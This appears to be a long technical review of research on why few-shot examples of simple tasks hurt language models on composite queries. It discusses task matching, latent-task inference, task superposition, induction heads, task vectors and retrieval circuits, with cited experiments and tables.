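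The edited reviews still belonged to one task. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, put examples of two different tasks in the same prompt, which is closer to what happens in a mixed prompt. They trained small transformers from scratch on pairs of numbers and outputs. Some sequences followed a linear function and others a quadratic one:

$$y = x^\top w \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = \frac{(x^{\odot 2})^\top w}{\sqrt{3}}$$

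Here $x$ is a pair of numbers, $x^{\odot 2}$ is that pair with each number squared, and $w$ is a pair of weights that the model has to infer from the examples. In the main test, a prompt contained up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, and then a quadratic query.

Without linear examples, the error was close to zero once the prompt had more than two quadratic examples. Each increase in the number of linear examples raised the error. Adding more quadratic examples lowered it again, but by less each time. When only a few quadratic examples followed the linear ones, the first few linear examples caused most of the increase in error. The pattern was much the same when the order of the two tasks was reversed.

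The one exception was that a small number of linear examples could reduce the error when the prompt contained very few quadratic ones. Rød and colleagues think the linear examples steered the model towards quadratic functions with smaller coefficients. This resembles the hoped-for effect of simple-task examples, since evidence from another task helped while direct evidence was scarce, but it disappeared once the prompt contained a few more quadratic examples.

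Recovery depended heavily on how the models were trained. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest on quadratic queries, though they had lost some of their ability to predict linear functions. Models trained on both in random order recovered least.

The errors of these transformers are easier to explain than those of the models given prompts with `*` and `#`. No sequence in their training had ever switched from one function to another, and nothing in the test prompts marked the switch. A model trained this way would be expected to fit a single function to all the examples. In a mixed prompt, by contrast, the operators mark which task each example belongs to.

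Rød and colleagues warn against applying their measurements to large pretrained models, but they cite an earlier test of one, Vicuna-13B, by Coleman and colleagues. Vicuna-13B answered every question correctly when each short story had its own prompt, but only about 75% of them when eight stories shared a prompt. So interference between separate pieces of a prompt is not limited to tiny networks, although the prompt also became longer in that test.

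### How much of the harm is due to composition?

In an ablation by Liu and colleagues, the composite examples and the query used different operators from the simple-task examples. Adding more simple-task examples then had little effect, although the prompts still grew longer, which is evidence against length as the sole cause. The composite examples also became as diluted and as distant from the query as before, so neither dilution nor distance can explain much of the harm by itself.

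Dilution can still matter when the operators match. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that examples contribute roughly linearly to a model's internal representation of a task. If all examples had equal weight, the simple-task ones would make up 92% of the evidence at $k = 30$ and $k_c = 5$. The effect of changing the operators suggests that simple-task examples have much less weight when they don't look like the query. This fits the film-review results, where edited reviews lowered most small models' performance more than neutral facts did.

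The fall in accuracy therefore looks like a general weakness of few-shot prompting, in which examples interfere with a query that resembles them but requires something else. Composite queries are especially vulnerable because they contain the operators of both simple tasks, no matter how the prompt is written.

The lack of improvement seems specific to composition. An edited review contains nothing a model needs for an ordinary one, so the best the model can do is ignore the edit. But `* Dry Lie` → `Wet Stand` demonstrates the first step of the answer to `* Rich Humble #`, so a model that recognised the composition could gain from this example, while one that merely resisted interference would not. Telling the tasks apart is apparently not enough, since in tests by Liu and colleagues, labelling each example with its task raised accuracy but did not stop the decline.

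It is harder to say whether the models gain anything from the simple-task examples, because accuracy shows only the net effect. They might learn something about each operator but lose more through interference. One test would be to add examples that look as much like the query as `* Dry Lie` does but demonstrate an operation the query doesn't require. If these lowered accuracy more than the real simple-task examples do, the models would be getting some benefit from the real ones. If both lowered it equally, the relevance of the simple tasks would be making no difference.

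## What do models do with the simple-task examples?

Liu and colleagues write that in these failures, models may ignore the compositional structure of a prompt and treat simple-task examples as noise. "Ignoring" could mean three things. The simple-task examples might have no effect on the answer. They might bias the answer towards one simple task, so that the model only gives opposites or only swaps. Or the model might learn both operations but apply one of them at the wrong step.

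The simple-task examples clearly affect the model, since adding more of them lowers accuracy on composite queries. A model can also learn from them what `*` means, at least for a simple query like `* Dry Lie`. In a talk on the study, Liu and colleagues reported that models scored close to zero on simple queries without examples and solved them easily with examples.

### What the wrong answers contain

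For the task that combines opposites and swap, Liu and colleagues compared each output with three answers: the correct one, the result of taking opposites only, and the result of swapping only. For `* Rich Humble #`, these are `Proud Poor`, `Poor Proud` and `Humble Rich`. They kept ten swap examples and five composite examples in the prompt and varied the number of opposites examples. As that number increased, all three models plotted in the main text gave more opposites-only answers and fewer correct and swap-only answers.

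The shift in errors is more informative than the fall in accuracy. A longer prompt might make a model worse in general, but length alone doesn't explain why the errors shifted towards the one task that gained examples.

The trend was the same when the prompt contained no swap examples, so the confusion doesn't require two competing simple tasks. Conversely, with ten examples of each simple task, adding composite examples made correct answers more common and one-task answers rarer. Liu and colleagues showed this for Llama 2 70B on opposites and swap, and for Llama 2 7B on past tense and swap.

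They conclude that a model may match the query to examples of any task in the prompt and then perform only that task. This task matching corresponds to the second meaning of "ignoring", a pull towards one simple task. The published tests vary the number of opposites examples but not the number of swap examples, so they don't show whether the pull is equally strong for both tasks.

Some one-task answers may come from a different error, because applying either operation twice cancels it out. A model can get `Humble Rich` by only swapping, or by taking opposites twice and swapping once. Liu and colleagues did see models repeat an operation at the wrong step when the examples included intermediate results, but you can't tell this from a final answer alone. Still, task matching is the simpler explanation for the main trend, since it's hard to see why extra opposites examples would make a model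 swap twice.

### Replacing the operators or the words

To test which features models might use to match queries to examples, Liu and colleagues borrowed parts from an unrelated task, in which parentheses mean "write these words in capitals". They changed either the operators or the content of the composite examples, adjusted the query or its expected answer to fit, and left the simple-task examples unchanged.

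| Version | Composite example | Query | Expected answer | Effect of more simple-task examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `* Eager Proud #` → `Humble Listless` | `* Rich Humble #` | `Proud Poor` | Accuracy falls |
| New operators | `( Eager Proud )` → `Humble Listless` | `( Rich Humble )` | `Proud Poor` | Little change |
| New content | `* Accept Low #` → `ACCEPT LOW` | `* Rich Humble #` | `RICH HUMBLE` | Accuracy still tends to fall |

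The detailed results, which cover four composite tasks with two or five composite examples in the prompt, are slightly less clear-cut than the table. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues say only that the harm was less significant with new operators than before. New content also changed the trend in some models, so the words must matter somewhat.

The test with new operators shows that similar words aren't enough to cause the harm. Adding examples like `* Dry Lie` made little difference, even though they contain two ordinary words, as `( Rich Humble )` does. The simple-task examples seem to do much harm only when they share a symbol with the query.

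Relying on symbols in this way is sensible, because nothing in the modified prompt connects parentheses with `*` or `#`. A careful human reader would also set the simple-task examples aside. In the original prompt, the symbols do connect the examples, but the models use that connection badly. They respond to a shared symbol by copying what an example does, instead of using it to work out what each symbol contributes to the answer. So they usually do use the examples but ignore the relation between them.

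The test with new content is weaker evidence than it looks. It makes `*` and `#` together mean "capitals", which contradicts what the simple-task examples show about each symbol. A model that only took opposites would get the answer wrong, but so would one that correctly combined the two simple tasks and wrote `Proud Poor`. Extra simple-task examples could therefore lower accuracy by increasing either task matching or composition, and Liu and colleagues report only accuracy for this test. Sorting the wrong answers, as in the first experiment, would show which increased.

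Other research has found that models depend heavily on the fixed parts of a prompt. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that removing the template tokens, which format each example, almost always hurt performance more than removing other kinds of words. It also found that information moves from the content words to the template tokens as the network processes the prompt, so a model can depend on a template token partly because it holds information about the content. Likewise, the importance of operators in Liu and colleagues' tests does not prove that models ignore the words.

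### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

One influential theory treats a prompt as evidence about a task that the model has to infer. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that the sentences in a document tend to be related. A biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, which they call a latent concept. The same kind of inference leads to "Polish" when a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then continues "Marie Curie was".

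Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, write this idea as a sum over possible tasks:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

For each task, the first factor is how probable the output would be if that were the task, and the second is how probable the task is, given the prompt. If a model gives most of its weight to "take opposites", then `Poor Proud` becomes the most probable answer to `* Rich Humble #`. Xiong and colleagues call the formula an over-simplification of how a language model works, but it makes the idea of task matching precise.

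The weights follow from Bayes' rule, which favours tasks that make the examples probable. Xie and colleagues compare each candidate concept $\theta$ with the true one, $\theta^*$. After $n$ examples, $S_n$, and a query, $x$, the evidence for $\theta$ relative to $\theta^*$ is

$$\frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)} = e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$$

where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-ratio per example. If this average settles at a negative number, the weight of the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens when each example carries enough information to outweigh the disruption from joining unrelated examples, which rarely follow each other in ordinary text.

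They also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, up to 64, and with the length of each example. But in-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

The theory assumes that all examples in a prompt share one concept. A mixed prompt may violate this assumption, depending on what counts as a concept. Suppose a model could consider only three: opposites, swap, and the composite task as a single operation. Each example would then be very improbable under the two concepts it doesn't belong to. If every such mismatch multiplies a concept's weight by a small factor $\varepsilon$, and all three start out equally probable, then

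$$P(\text{task } j \mid \text{prompt}) \propto \varepsilon^{\,n - n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of examples of task $j$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, twelve opposites examples against ten swap examples would make "opposites" a hundred times as probable as "swap". A small lead decides almost everything. With 30 examples of each simple task and two composite ones, the composite task would be left with practically no weight, even if the query counted as one more example of it.

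In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) describe a related limit on ideal Bayesian predictors, which usually settle on a single task as evidence accumulates. They trained small networks on flips of coins with every possible bias, then looked for a prefix that would make a network predict optimally when a coin's bias was either 0.2 or 0.8. They found that no prefix could do this. Coin flips narrow the network's estimate around a single value, so they can't restrict it to two separate ones.

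But a concept could also be a rule that covers the whole prompt: `*` means opposites, `#` means swap, and an input with both symbols requires both operations. Every example in the mixed prompt fits this rule. If the rule is among the model's concepts, each simple-task example is evidence for it, and accuracy should rise or stay level. So the hidden-task account predicts that simple-task examples are harmful only if such rules are missing from the model's set of concepts, or so improbable that the examples can't make up for it.

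It is hard to tell whether a language model has such rules, because nobody can list the concepts in its training data. Xie and colleagues suggest that models might handle some new concepts by splitting them into parts, such as meaning and syntax, and recombining the parts. This would be composition, but the theory doesn't show that models can do it.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to a case closer to the prompts with `*` and `#`. It considers instructions that a model never saw paired with the intended task, such as a company's private label for a familiar operation. If the same label appears throughout the prompt, its misleading effect stays fixed while the evidence from the examples grows. In the paper's idealised predictor, the remaining error after $N$ examples is at most $\beta e^{-\alpha N}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive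 constants. The result applies to a real model only if the model behaves much like this predictor. If it does, the result would explain how the model learns the meaning of `*` from opposites examples alone.

Tong and colleagues also consider whole tasks that had zero probability in training. A model can't select such a task directly, but it may still complete the task by following a plan made of familiar subtasks, with errors that add up over the steps. Their analysis takes the plan as given, but in a mixed prompt much of the difficulty is finding the plan, because the model isn't told that `* Rich Humble #` requires taking opposites and then swapping them.

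### Several tasks at once

The calculation with $\varepsilon$ implies that a model should commit to one task almost completely. Xiong and colleagues found that language models often don't. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B prompts with 20 examples of each of three or four tasks, in random order. In one set of prompts, the four tasks were to write a sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. In another, the three tasks were to give a country's capital, its continent or its name in uppercase.

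The researchers measured the probability the model gave each possible answer, not just which answer it wrote. In all four sets of prompts, every model gave substantial probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The researchers call this task superposition.

The split was uneven, although the prompts contained equal numbers of examples of each task. In one addition prompt, one form of the sum received 52% of the probability and the other three between 11 and 22% each. The split also varied by model. Llama 3 favoured digits and Qwen favoured English, while GPT-3.5 did not strongly favour any form on addition but strongly favoured capitals in the prompts about countries. When the tasks were to give a word's first or last letter, all three models gave the last letter almost no probability.

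Xiong and colleagues then trained a small GPT-2 model, with about 86 million parameters, from scratch. Each task was to return the character at a particular position in an eight-character string, and each training prompt contained examples of only one task. They tested the model on prompts that mixed examples of two tasks, returning the second character and returning the sixth. The probabilities it gave the two answers roughly matched each task's share of the examples. A model trained to add a fixed number to its input behaved similarly.

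Xiong and colleagues interpret their findings as support for the hidden-task account, but the small GPT-2's behavior fits it poorly. No training prompt mixed two tasks, so if the model had inferred a single task, as its training rewarded, it should have given nearly all its probability to whichever task had more examples. The model's gradual split looks more like an average over the examples than an inference about which task generated them all.

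Xiong and colleagues prove that a transformer can in principle compute such an average. They designed a seven-layer network that checks which task each example fits, averages the results and weights each task's answer accordingly. This doesn't show that trained models do the same, but they also found that blending two tasks' internal representations, known as task vectors, reproduces part of the effect in Llama 3 8B.

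Larger models followed the proportions more closely. Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen 1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on prompts containing 60 examples of six arithmetic tasks, in equal or unequal numbers. The probabilities in the 7B and 14B models were close to each task's share of the examples.

When a model's probability is split between tasks, its answer usually still follows only one of them, because the model tends to continue with a single task once it has written the first token. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse. It would explain how such a model can still write `Poor Proud`, since the rest of the opposites-only answer follows naturally after `Poor`.

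All the tasks in Xiong and colleagues' prompts accept the same query, and `91 + 83` contains no hint about whether the answer should be in digits or in French, so it is reasonable for a model to split the probability among the tasks. But in the prompts with operators, the query does contain a clue. `* Rich Humble #` has an operator on each side, like every composite example in its prompt and unlike any simple-task example. A model that considered only the number of examples of each kind would be ignoring this clue.

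### Is matching proportional to the number of examples?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the probability of matching a task is proportional to the number of its examples, based on how the answers changed in their first experiment. The trends they report show that the probability rises with the number of examples, but their accuracy figures contradict proportionality.

With $k = 30$ and $k_c = 2$, only 2 of the 62 examples are composite. A model that chose tasks at random in proportion to their number of examples would do the composite task about 3% of the time, and one that always chose the task with the most examples would never do it. Yet every model averaged at least 32% accuracy in this setting.

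The claim fails even under generous scoring. If doing only one of the two operations earned half a point on every task, which overstates the credit available, a model that did the composite task 3% of the time would score at most about 52%. Ten of the twelve models scored higher.

A looser rule might still hold, in which examples that resemble the query count for more. Let one composite example count as much as $r$ simple-task examples. The composite task's share is then

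$$\frac{k_c\, r}{k_c\, r + 2k}$$

Setting this share equal to a model's accuracy, $a$, at $k = 30$ and $k_c = 2$ gives $r = 30a/(1-a)$. The table shows $r$ for six models.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Simple-task examples that one composite example would have to outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6 | 15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 30 |
| Llama 13B | 56.2 | 38 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.1 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 102 |
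| Llama 2 70B | 80.8 | 126 |

These figures are rough because they treat every wrong answer as a case of task matching. A model that recognised the composite task but didn't know the opposite of "eager" would also lose accuracy, and the true $r$ would then be higher. Even so, resemblance to the query must matter a great deal.

The looser rule also fits the data poorly. For Llama 13B, with $r = 38$, it predicts that accuracy, averaged over the five values of $k_c$, should fall by about 25 points as $k$ goes from 2 to 30. The measured fall was 7.5 points, so the rule overstates how much the number of examples affects average accuracy. One possible reason is that the average includes tasks on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, where extra examples change few of its answers. The rule might still describe the tasks in between, such as opposites and swap in a capable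 model.

An example's weight might also depend on how clearly it identifies its task. Wang and colleagues, studying how few-shot examples add up, built prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one. An ambiguous example might fit both "copy the input" and "change a letter", for instance. The attention heads that carry task information still gave more weight to the clear examples, and this preference grew when examples could also draw on information from earlier ones.

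Clarity alone can't explain why composite examples weigh so much in a mixed prompt, though, because a simple-task example like `* Dry Lie` → `Wet Stand` also shows plainly that the task is to give opposites. The composite examples differ by containing both of the query's operators, in the same positions. A simple-task example contains only one, but that is apparently enough for it to compete with them.

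## How do models extract a task from examples?

In a mixed prompt, models seem to weight each example by how closely it resembles the query. How they do this can't be determined from their answers, nor can whether the same mechanism could use `* Dry Lie` → `Wet Stand` as a worked example of one step in answering `* Rich Humble #`. To use it that way, a model must match each simple-task example to the step of the composite task that it demonstrates (step alignment).

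Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for in-context learning, mostly after studying prompts that demonstrate a single task. None of the studies behind them used a prompt that mixes `*`, `#` and `* #` examples, so we can only infer how each mechanism would handle such a prompt.

### Induction heads

The simplest mechanism is copying. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head predicts B. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads are a main source of in-context learning, and gave six lines of evidence. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), one is that the heads appear at the same point in training when in-context learning sharply improves.

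To continue the sequence "A B … A" with B, an induction head needs two layers of attention, because B's initial representation contains no information about A. In the first layer, B attends to the token before it and copies A's identity into its own residual stream. In the second, the later A attends to the position containing that copy and copies B's identity into its own residual stream.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer network to look up an item's label in a list of items and labels (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). Under idealised assumptions, they proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In practice, only three of these mattered, and together they formed an induction head. The network's error dropped as these three grew, and it dropped slightly sooner when the other 16 were fixed at zero.

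Literal copying can't solve the tasks with `*` and `#`, however. In the prompts of Liu and colleagues, each line starts with "input:" or "output:", and the model writes its answer after the last "output:". An induction head would promote the words that followed earlier copies of that marker, such as `Wet`, `Less` and `Humble`. But the answer to `* Rich Humble #` begins with `Proud`, which appears in the prompt only as part of another input.

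Models don't copy reliably even when copying is enough to solve the task. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 70B 32 examples that paired category names with random tokens. The query always repeated one of the examples, so a perfect induction head would have scored 100%. The model averaged 93 to 94% on the datasets with few categories but only 60% on the one with many, and its scores varied widely between random pairings. Li, Hou and colleagues take this variation as evidence against the existence of heads that can copy any pattern.

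### Task vectors

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues found that a model can compress a task into a single internal state. They gave the model a prompt such as `hot → cold, up → down, dark →` and saved its state at the last arrow, partway through the layers. They then ran a prompt with no examples, such as `big →`, and replaced the state at its arrow with the saved one, which they called a task vector. The remaining layers tended to carry out the task from the first prompt, here by giving the opposite of "big". In the same year, Todd and colleagues built a similar vector, called a function vector, from the outputs of the attention heads that most affected the answer, and showed that it also worked in ordinary text.

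The transplant is good evidence because the second prompt contains no examples that could explain the result. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated it with Llama 13B on several kinds of task in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. Average accuracy rose from 10% to 72%, about as high as with two real examples in the prompt.

Dong and colleagues suggest that a task vector works like one artificial example, made by blending the real ones. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and outputs of the examples, written as lists of numbers, the blend is

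$$\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

where the $\beta_i$ are weights. In the simplified network that they analyse, the prediction for a query $x_q$ is then proportional to

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}\,(\bar{x}^\top x_q)$$

The bracketed term is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of $\bar{y}$. The vector can therefore represent only rank-one mappings.

Such a mapping fails on a task that must work in both directions. Suppose it must turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. Both $x$ and $y$ are outputs, so both are multiples of $\bar{y}$, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the mapping twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A single vector can therefore copy or negate its input, but it can't swap lower and upper case.

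Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama 7B with prompts that mixed a task and its inverse, such as `a → A, B → b, c → C`. The table shows percent accuracy with ten examples in the prompt and with a task vector in their place.

| Pair of tasks | Each direction alone, examples | Each direction alone, vector | Mixed, examples | Mixed, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100, 100 | 91, 99 | 100 | 55 |
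| English and French | 83, 82 | 84, 70 | 54 | 35 |
| Present and past tense | 98, 99 | 91, 96 | 52 | 33 |
| Singular and plural | 88, 94 | 78, 89 | 76 | 51 |

The vector also did well on the two exceptions the theory allows, copying letters (98%) and giving opposites (73%, compared with 83% with examples). Opposites count as an exception only if the model represents a word's opposite roughly as the negative of that word.

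This is the closest test of these mechanisms to a mixed prompt with operators. The case of a letter or the tense of a verb shows which direction to apply, as `*` and `#` show which task to perform. Mixing directions also lowered performance when the examples stayed in the prompt, most of all for present and past tense, so the limits of a single vector can't be the only cause. Part of the drop may come from having fewer examples of each direction.

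If the theory holds for a prompt with `*`, `#` and `* #`, the task vector would be a blend of all three kinds of example. More opposites examples would move it towards opposites, which would fit the rise in opposites-only answers. But adding a vector for opposites to a vector for swap produces something like task superposition, in which nothing makes one task act on the other's result. A single task vector therefore can't support step alignment, although separate vectors for separate steps might.

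### What a single vector leaves out

Swapping may be especially hard to compress. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared ways of replacing eight examples with saved activations in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*. Task vectors worked well for writing words in capitals but almost never worked for reversing the input, which is closely related to swapping two words. The last column of the table shows their own method, and all figures are percentages.

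| Model | Capitals, examples | Capitals, task vector | Reversal, examples | Reversal, task vector | Reversal, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 92 | 44 | 2 | 39 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 95 | 67 | 9 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 87 | 22 | 1 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 88 | 48 | 6 | 52 |

The new method starts from an exact description of what examples do to an attention head. If $u$ is the head's output and $w$ is the share of its attention that falls outside the examples, then

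$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $u'$ is what the head would output with the examples masked, and $b$ is what it draws from the examples. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues averaged $w$ and $b$ over several prompts for every head, then applied them to a prompt without examples. The result still depends on the query, because $w$ multiplies whatever the head computes from it.

The method also stores far more information than a single vector does, which may explain some of its advantage. Its accuracy depends on where it intervenes. In Qwen3 4B, intervening only on the fixed parts of the prompt template was enough for 100% accuracy on capitals, but the same restriction cut accuracy on reversal from 39% to 8%. For reversal, the effect of the examples evidently has to reach the words of the query and the answer too.

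For a mixed prompt, the contribution of the examples splits into three sums, one for each kind:

$$b = b_{*} + b_{\#} + b_{*\#}$$

By the definition of attention, if additional opposites examples attract attention, something else must receive less, possibly the composite examples. It is not known whether later layers merge the three parts or use them in turn. Heads in an early layer could draw mainly on `*` examples and heads in a later layer on `#` examples, which would be step alignment. The equation permits this but gives no reason to expect it.

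### Copying and memory in small transformers

Induction heads and task vectors may be alternative solutions to the same problem. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences that were each generated by one of a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

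A network can predict the next state by generalising, which here means counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. It can also memorise the training chains, infer which one it is seeing and use that chain's stored probabilities. If $n_{ab}$ is how often state $b$ has followed state $a$, and $T^{(k)}_{ab}$ is the probability of that step in chain $k$, the two strategies are

$$P_{\text{generalise}}(b \mid a) \approx \frac{n_{ab}}{\sum_c n_{ac}}, \qquad P_{\text{memorise}}(b \mid a) \approx \sum_k P(k \mid \text{sequence})\, T^{(k)}_{ab}$$

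Each strategy also has a cruder version that uses only the frequency of each state, making four in all. To find the circuit behind each, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal between two components with its average and measured how much the prediction changed.

The better generalising circuit was an induction head. In the better memorising circuit, the first layer encoded pairs of neighbouring states, and the second layer's attention averaged these over the sequence. Gibson and colleagues call that average a task vector. Later components used it to select the stored probabilities. Networks trained on few chains memorised them, while networks trained on many learned to generalise. At intermediate numbers of chains, some networks generalised for a while and then switched to memorising.

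With a mixed prompt, the memorising circuit would average over examples of different tasks, which could interfere with each other. The induction circuit would mostly ignore examples that don't match the current state, but could only repeat continuations it had already seen. Neither circuit applies one chain to the result of another, so step alignment doesn't arise in either. This may be partly because the training data never required it, and a deeper network might apply several such circuits in sequence.

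### Recognising the answers and choosing between them

A model that labels film reviews has to recognise that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", and learn which reviews get which label. Pan and colleagues separated these abilities in 2023 by changing the labels in prompts. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traced them to different attention heads.

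They scored each head by what it adds to the residual stream at the last token, $a$. Let $w_y$ be the direction in the stream that makes label $y$ more probable, $y^*$ the right label, and $Pa$ the part of $a$ that lies in the space spanned by all the label directions. The scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average over wrong } y' \text{ of } \; a^\top (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

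An attention head with a high recognition score pushes the model towards the labels as a group, while one with a high learning score favours the correct label over the others. When Yang and colleagues added the heads' outputs to prompts without examples, recognition heads moved the model's internal state towards the space of labels, and learning heads rotated it within that space.

Induction heads tended to rank higher for recognition than for learning. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. Copying words from earlier answers apparently helps a model identify the kind of answer to give more than it helps the model choose the right one.

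For `* Rich Humble #`, opposites, swaps and the two combined all produce a pair of ordinary words, so recognising the kind of answer does little to identify the right one. Recognition heads might promote `Poor`, `Humble` and `Proud` alike. The result would then depend on the learning heads, and extra opposites examples could make them promote `Poor`. If this inference is right, the one-task answers that Liu and colleagues found are failures of task learning, with recognition intact.

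These scores couldn't detect step alignment even if it occurred, because a head that wrote `Poor` as an intermediate result for a later layer to swap would look like a head that promotes a wrong answer.

### A lookup table inside the prompt

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how models get from examples to an answer on a task with arbitrary labels. In their prompts, `The soup was cold and the waiter rude` might be labeled `bar`, and `A gorgeous evening with old friends` labeled `foo`. They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 4B in most detail.

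These models turn the examples into a kind of lookup table. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers, called writers, attend from each label to the sentence before it and add that sentence's class, such as "complaint", to the label's residual stream. The label token then holds a key (the class) and a value (the label itself). At the query, about ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare the new sentence's class with the stored keys and copy the labels whose keys match. About two dozen other heads, called brakes, suppress the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

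To test this, Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and moved activations from one to the other. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. When they swapped `foo` and `bar` throughout, 86% of the effect passed through the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87, of which 2.35 passed through the keys in the same layers. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class made almost no difference. Disabling twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers did not lower it.

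Gao and Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule and describe in-context learning in this setting as retrieval. This retrieval works only for classes the model already represents. When the labels depended on a property such as whether a count was odd or even, accuracy stayed at 50%, but rose to 71% when Gao and Gao wrote the missing key into the network by hand.

To handle `*` and `#`, the circuit's table would have to store operations as well as outputs, because copying `Wet Stand` doesn't help with a new pair of words. The circuit also has a gate that directs the readers' attention away from the labels unless some label has appeared more than once. This gate can't control every kind of in-context learning, because models can give opposites from examples whose outputs rarely repeat.

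Still, the readers' arithmetic suggests how examples might compete. Attention weights grow exponentially with how well a key matches. Suppose that composite examples match a composite query with score $L_c$ and simple-task examples with score $L_s$. Ignoring attention to the rest of the prompt, the composite examples receive the share

$$\frac{k_c e^{L_c}}{k_c e^{L_c} + 2k e^{L_s}} = \frac{k_c\, r}{k_c\, r + 2k}, \qquad r = e^{L_c - L_s}$$

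This is the same formula as the rule that one composite example counts as much as $r$ simple-task examples. The values of $r$ estimated from accuracy, 15 to 126, would correspond to a difference in match score of 2.7 to 4.8. A modest difference inside the network could therefore explain why sixty other examples don't outweigh two composite ones.

That rule predicted too steep a fall in accuracy for Llama 13B, and Gao and Gao's own formula failed in a similar way. They fitted it to prompts with 12 examples, and when prompts had 18, it predicted too much attention to matching labels for over 90% of heads. Each head seemed to give matching labels a nearly fixed share of its attention, however many there were. One reader head, for instance, gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine. If the heads that respond to simple-task examples also give them a fixed share, increasing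 the number of such examples from 20 to 60 would increase their influence much less than the formula implies. Nobody has measured this in a mixed prompt.

For the lookup to favour the composite examples, the model must also represent composite queries differently from simple ones. Liu and colleagues tested this in Mistral 7B by comparing the output of attention for 100 composite and 100 simple queries on opposites and swap. The prompt contained ten examples of each simple task and five composite ones. In the three layers they show, the outputs for queries of different kinds were as similar as those for queries of the same kind. The similarities were much lower on another composite task, which models perform well.

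Liu and colleagues conclude that the model fails to recognise the composition, but an overall similarity score could easily miss the relevant signal. The key that Gao and Gao found lies along a single direction in the residual stream, and two states can differ in that direction while matching in almost every other.

Even a perfect match would retrieve only what the composite examples show. To use the simple-task examples as steps, the model would need to look up "opposites", apply it, and then look up "swap" and apply that to the result. Gao and Gao's labelling task needs no second lookup, so the absence of one from their circuit doesn't show that models can't perform it.

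### Composing tasks from pretraining

Li and colleagues' structured task hypothesis is that a model uses the examples to select a composition of tasks it learned in pretraining. This hypothesis comes closest to predicting that models can use the compositional structure of a few-shot prompt. Li and colleagues contrast it with two others, that the model selects a single known task, as in the hidden-task account, and that it runs a general learning algorithm on the examples.

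Li and colleagues replaced the labels in three text-classification datasets with random tokens. Llama 2 70B started near chance but scored above 80% once the prompt contained enough examples. If models could only select single known tasks, its accuracy should have stayed near chance.

If models ran a general learning algorithm, consistently encoding the input words shouldn't matter much either. But with coded inputs and ordinary labels, the model scored at or below chance. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached about 50% on the same examples, compared with 41% for guessing. That lead is small, and a learning algorithm that relies on word meanings would also fail on coded text, so this result doesn't rule out every version of the idea.

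Li and colleagues instead treat arbitrary labelling as two tasks in sequence. The model classifies the text, then converts the ordinary label into the arbitrary one:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\text{label}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{label})\, P(\text{label} \mid \text{text})$$

This is composition by steps, with the ordinary label as the intermediate result. It implies that a conversion that is easy to learn by itself should also be easy as part of the longer task. Over 500 random conversions, the correlation between scores on the conversion alone and scores on the longer task was 0.34 to 0.42, so one accounted for only 12 to 18% of the variation in the other. Part of that correlation may not come from composition, because some tokens may be hard for the model to produce in either task.

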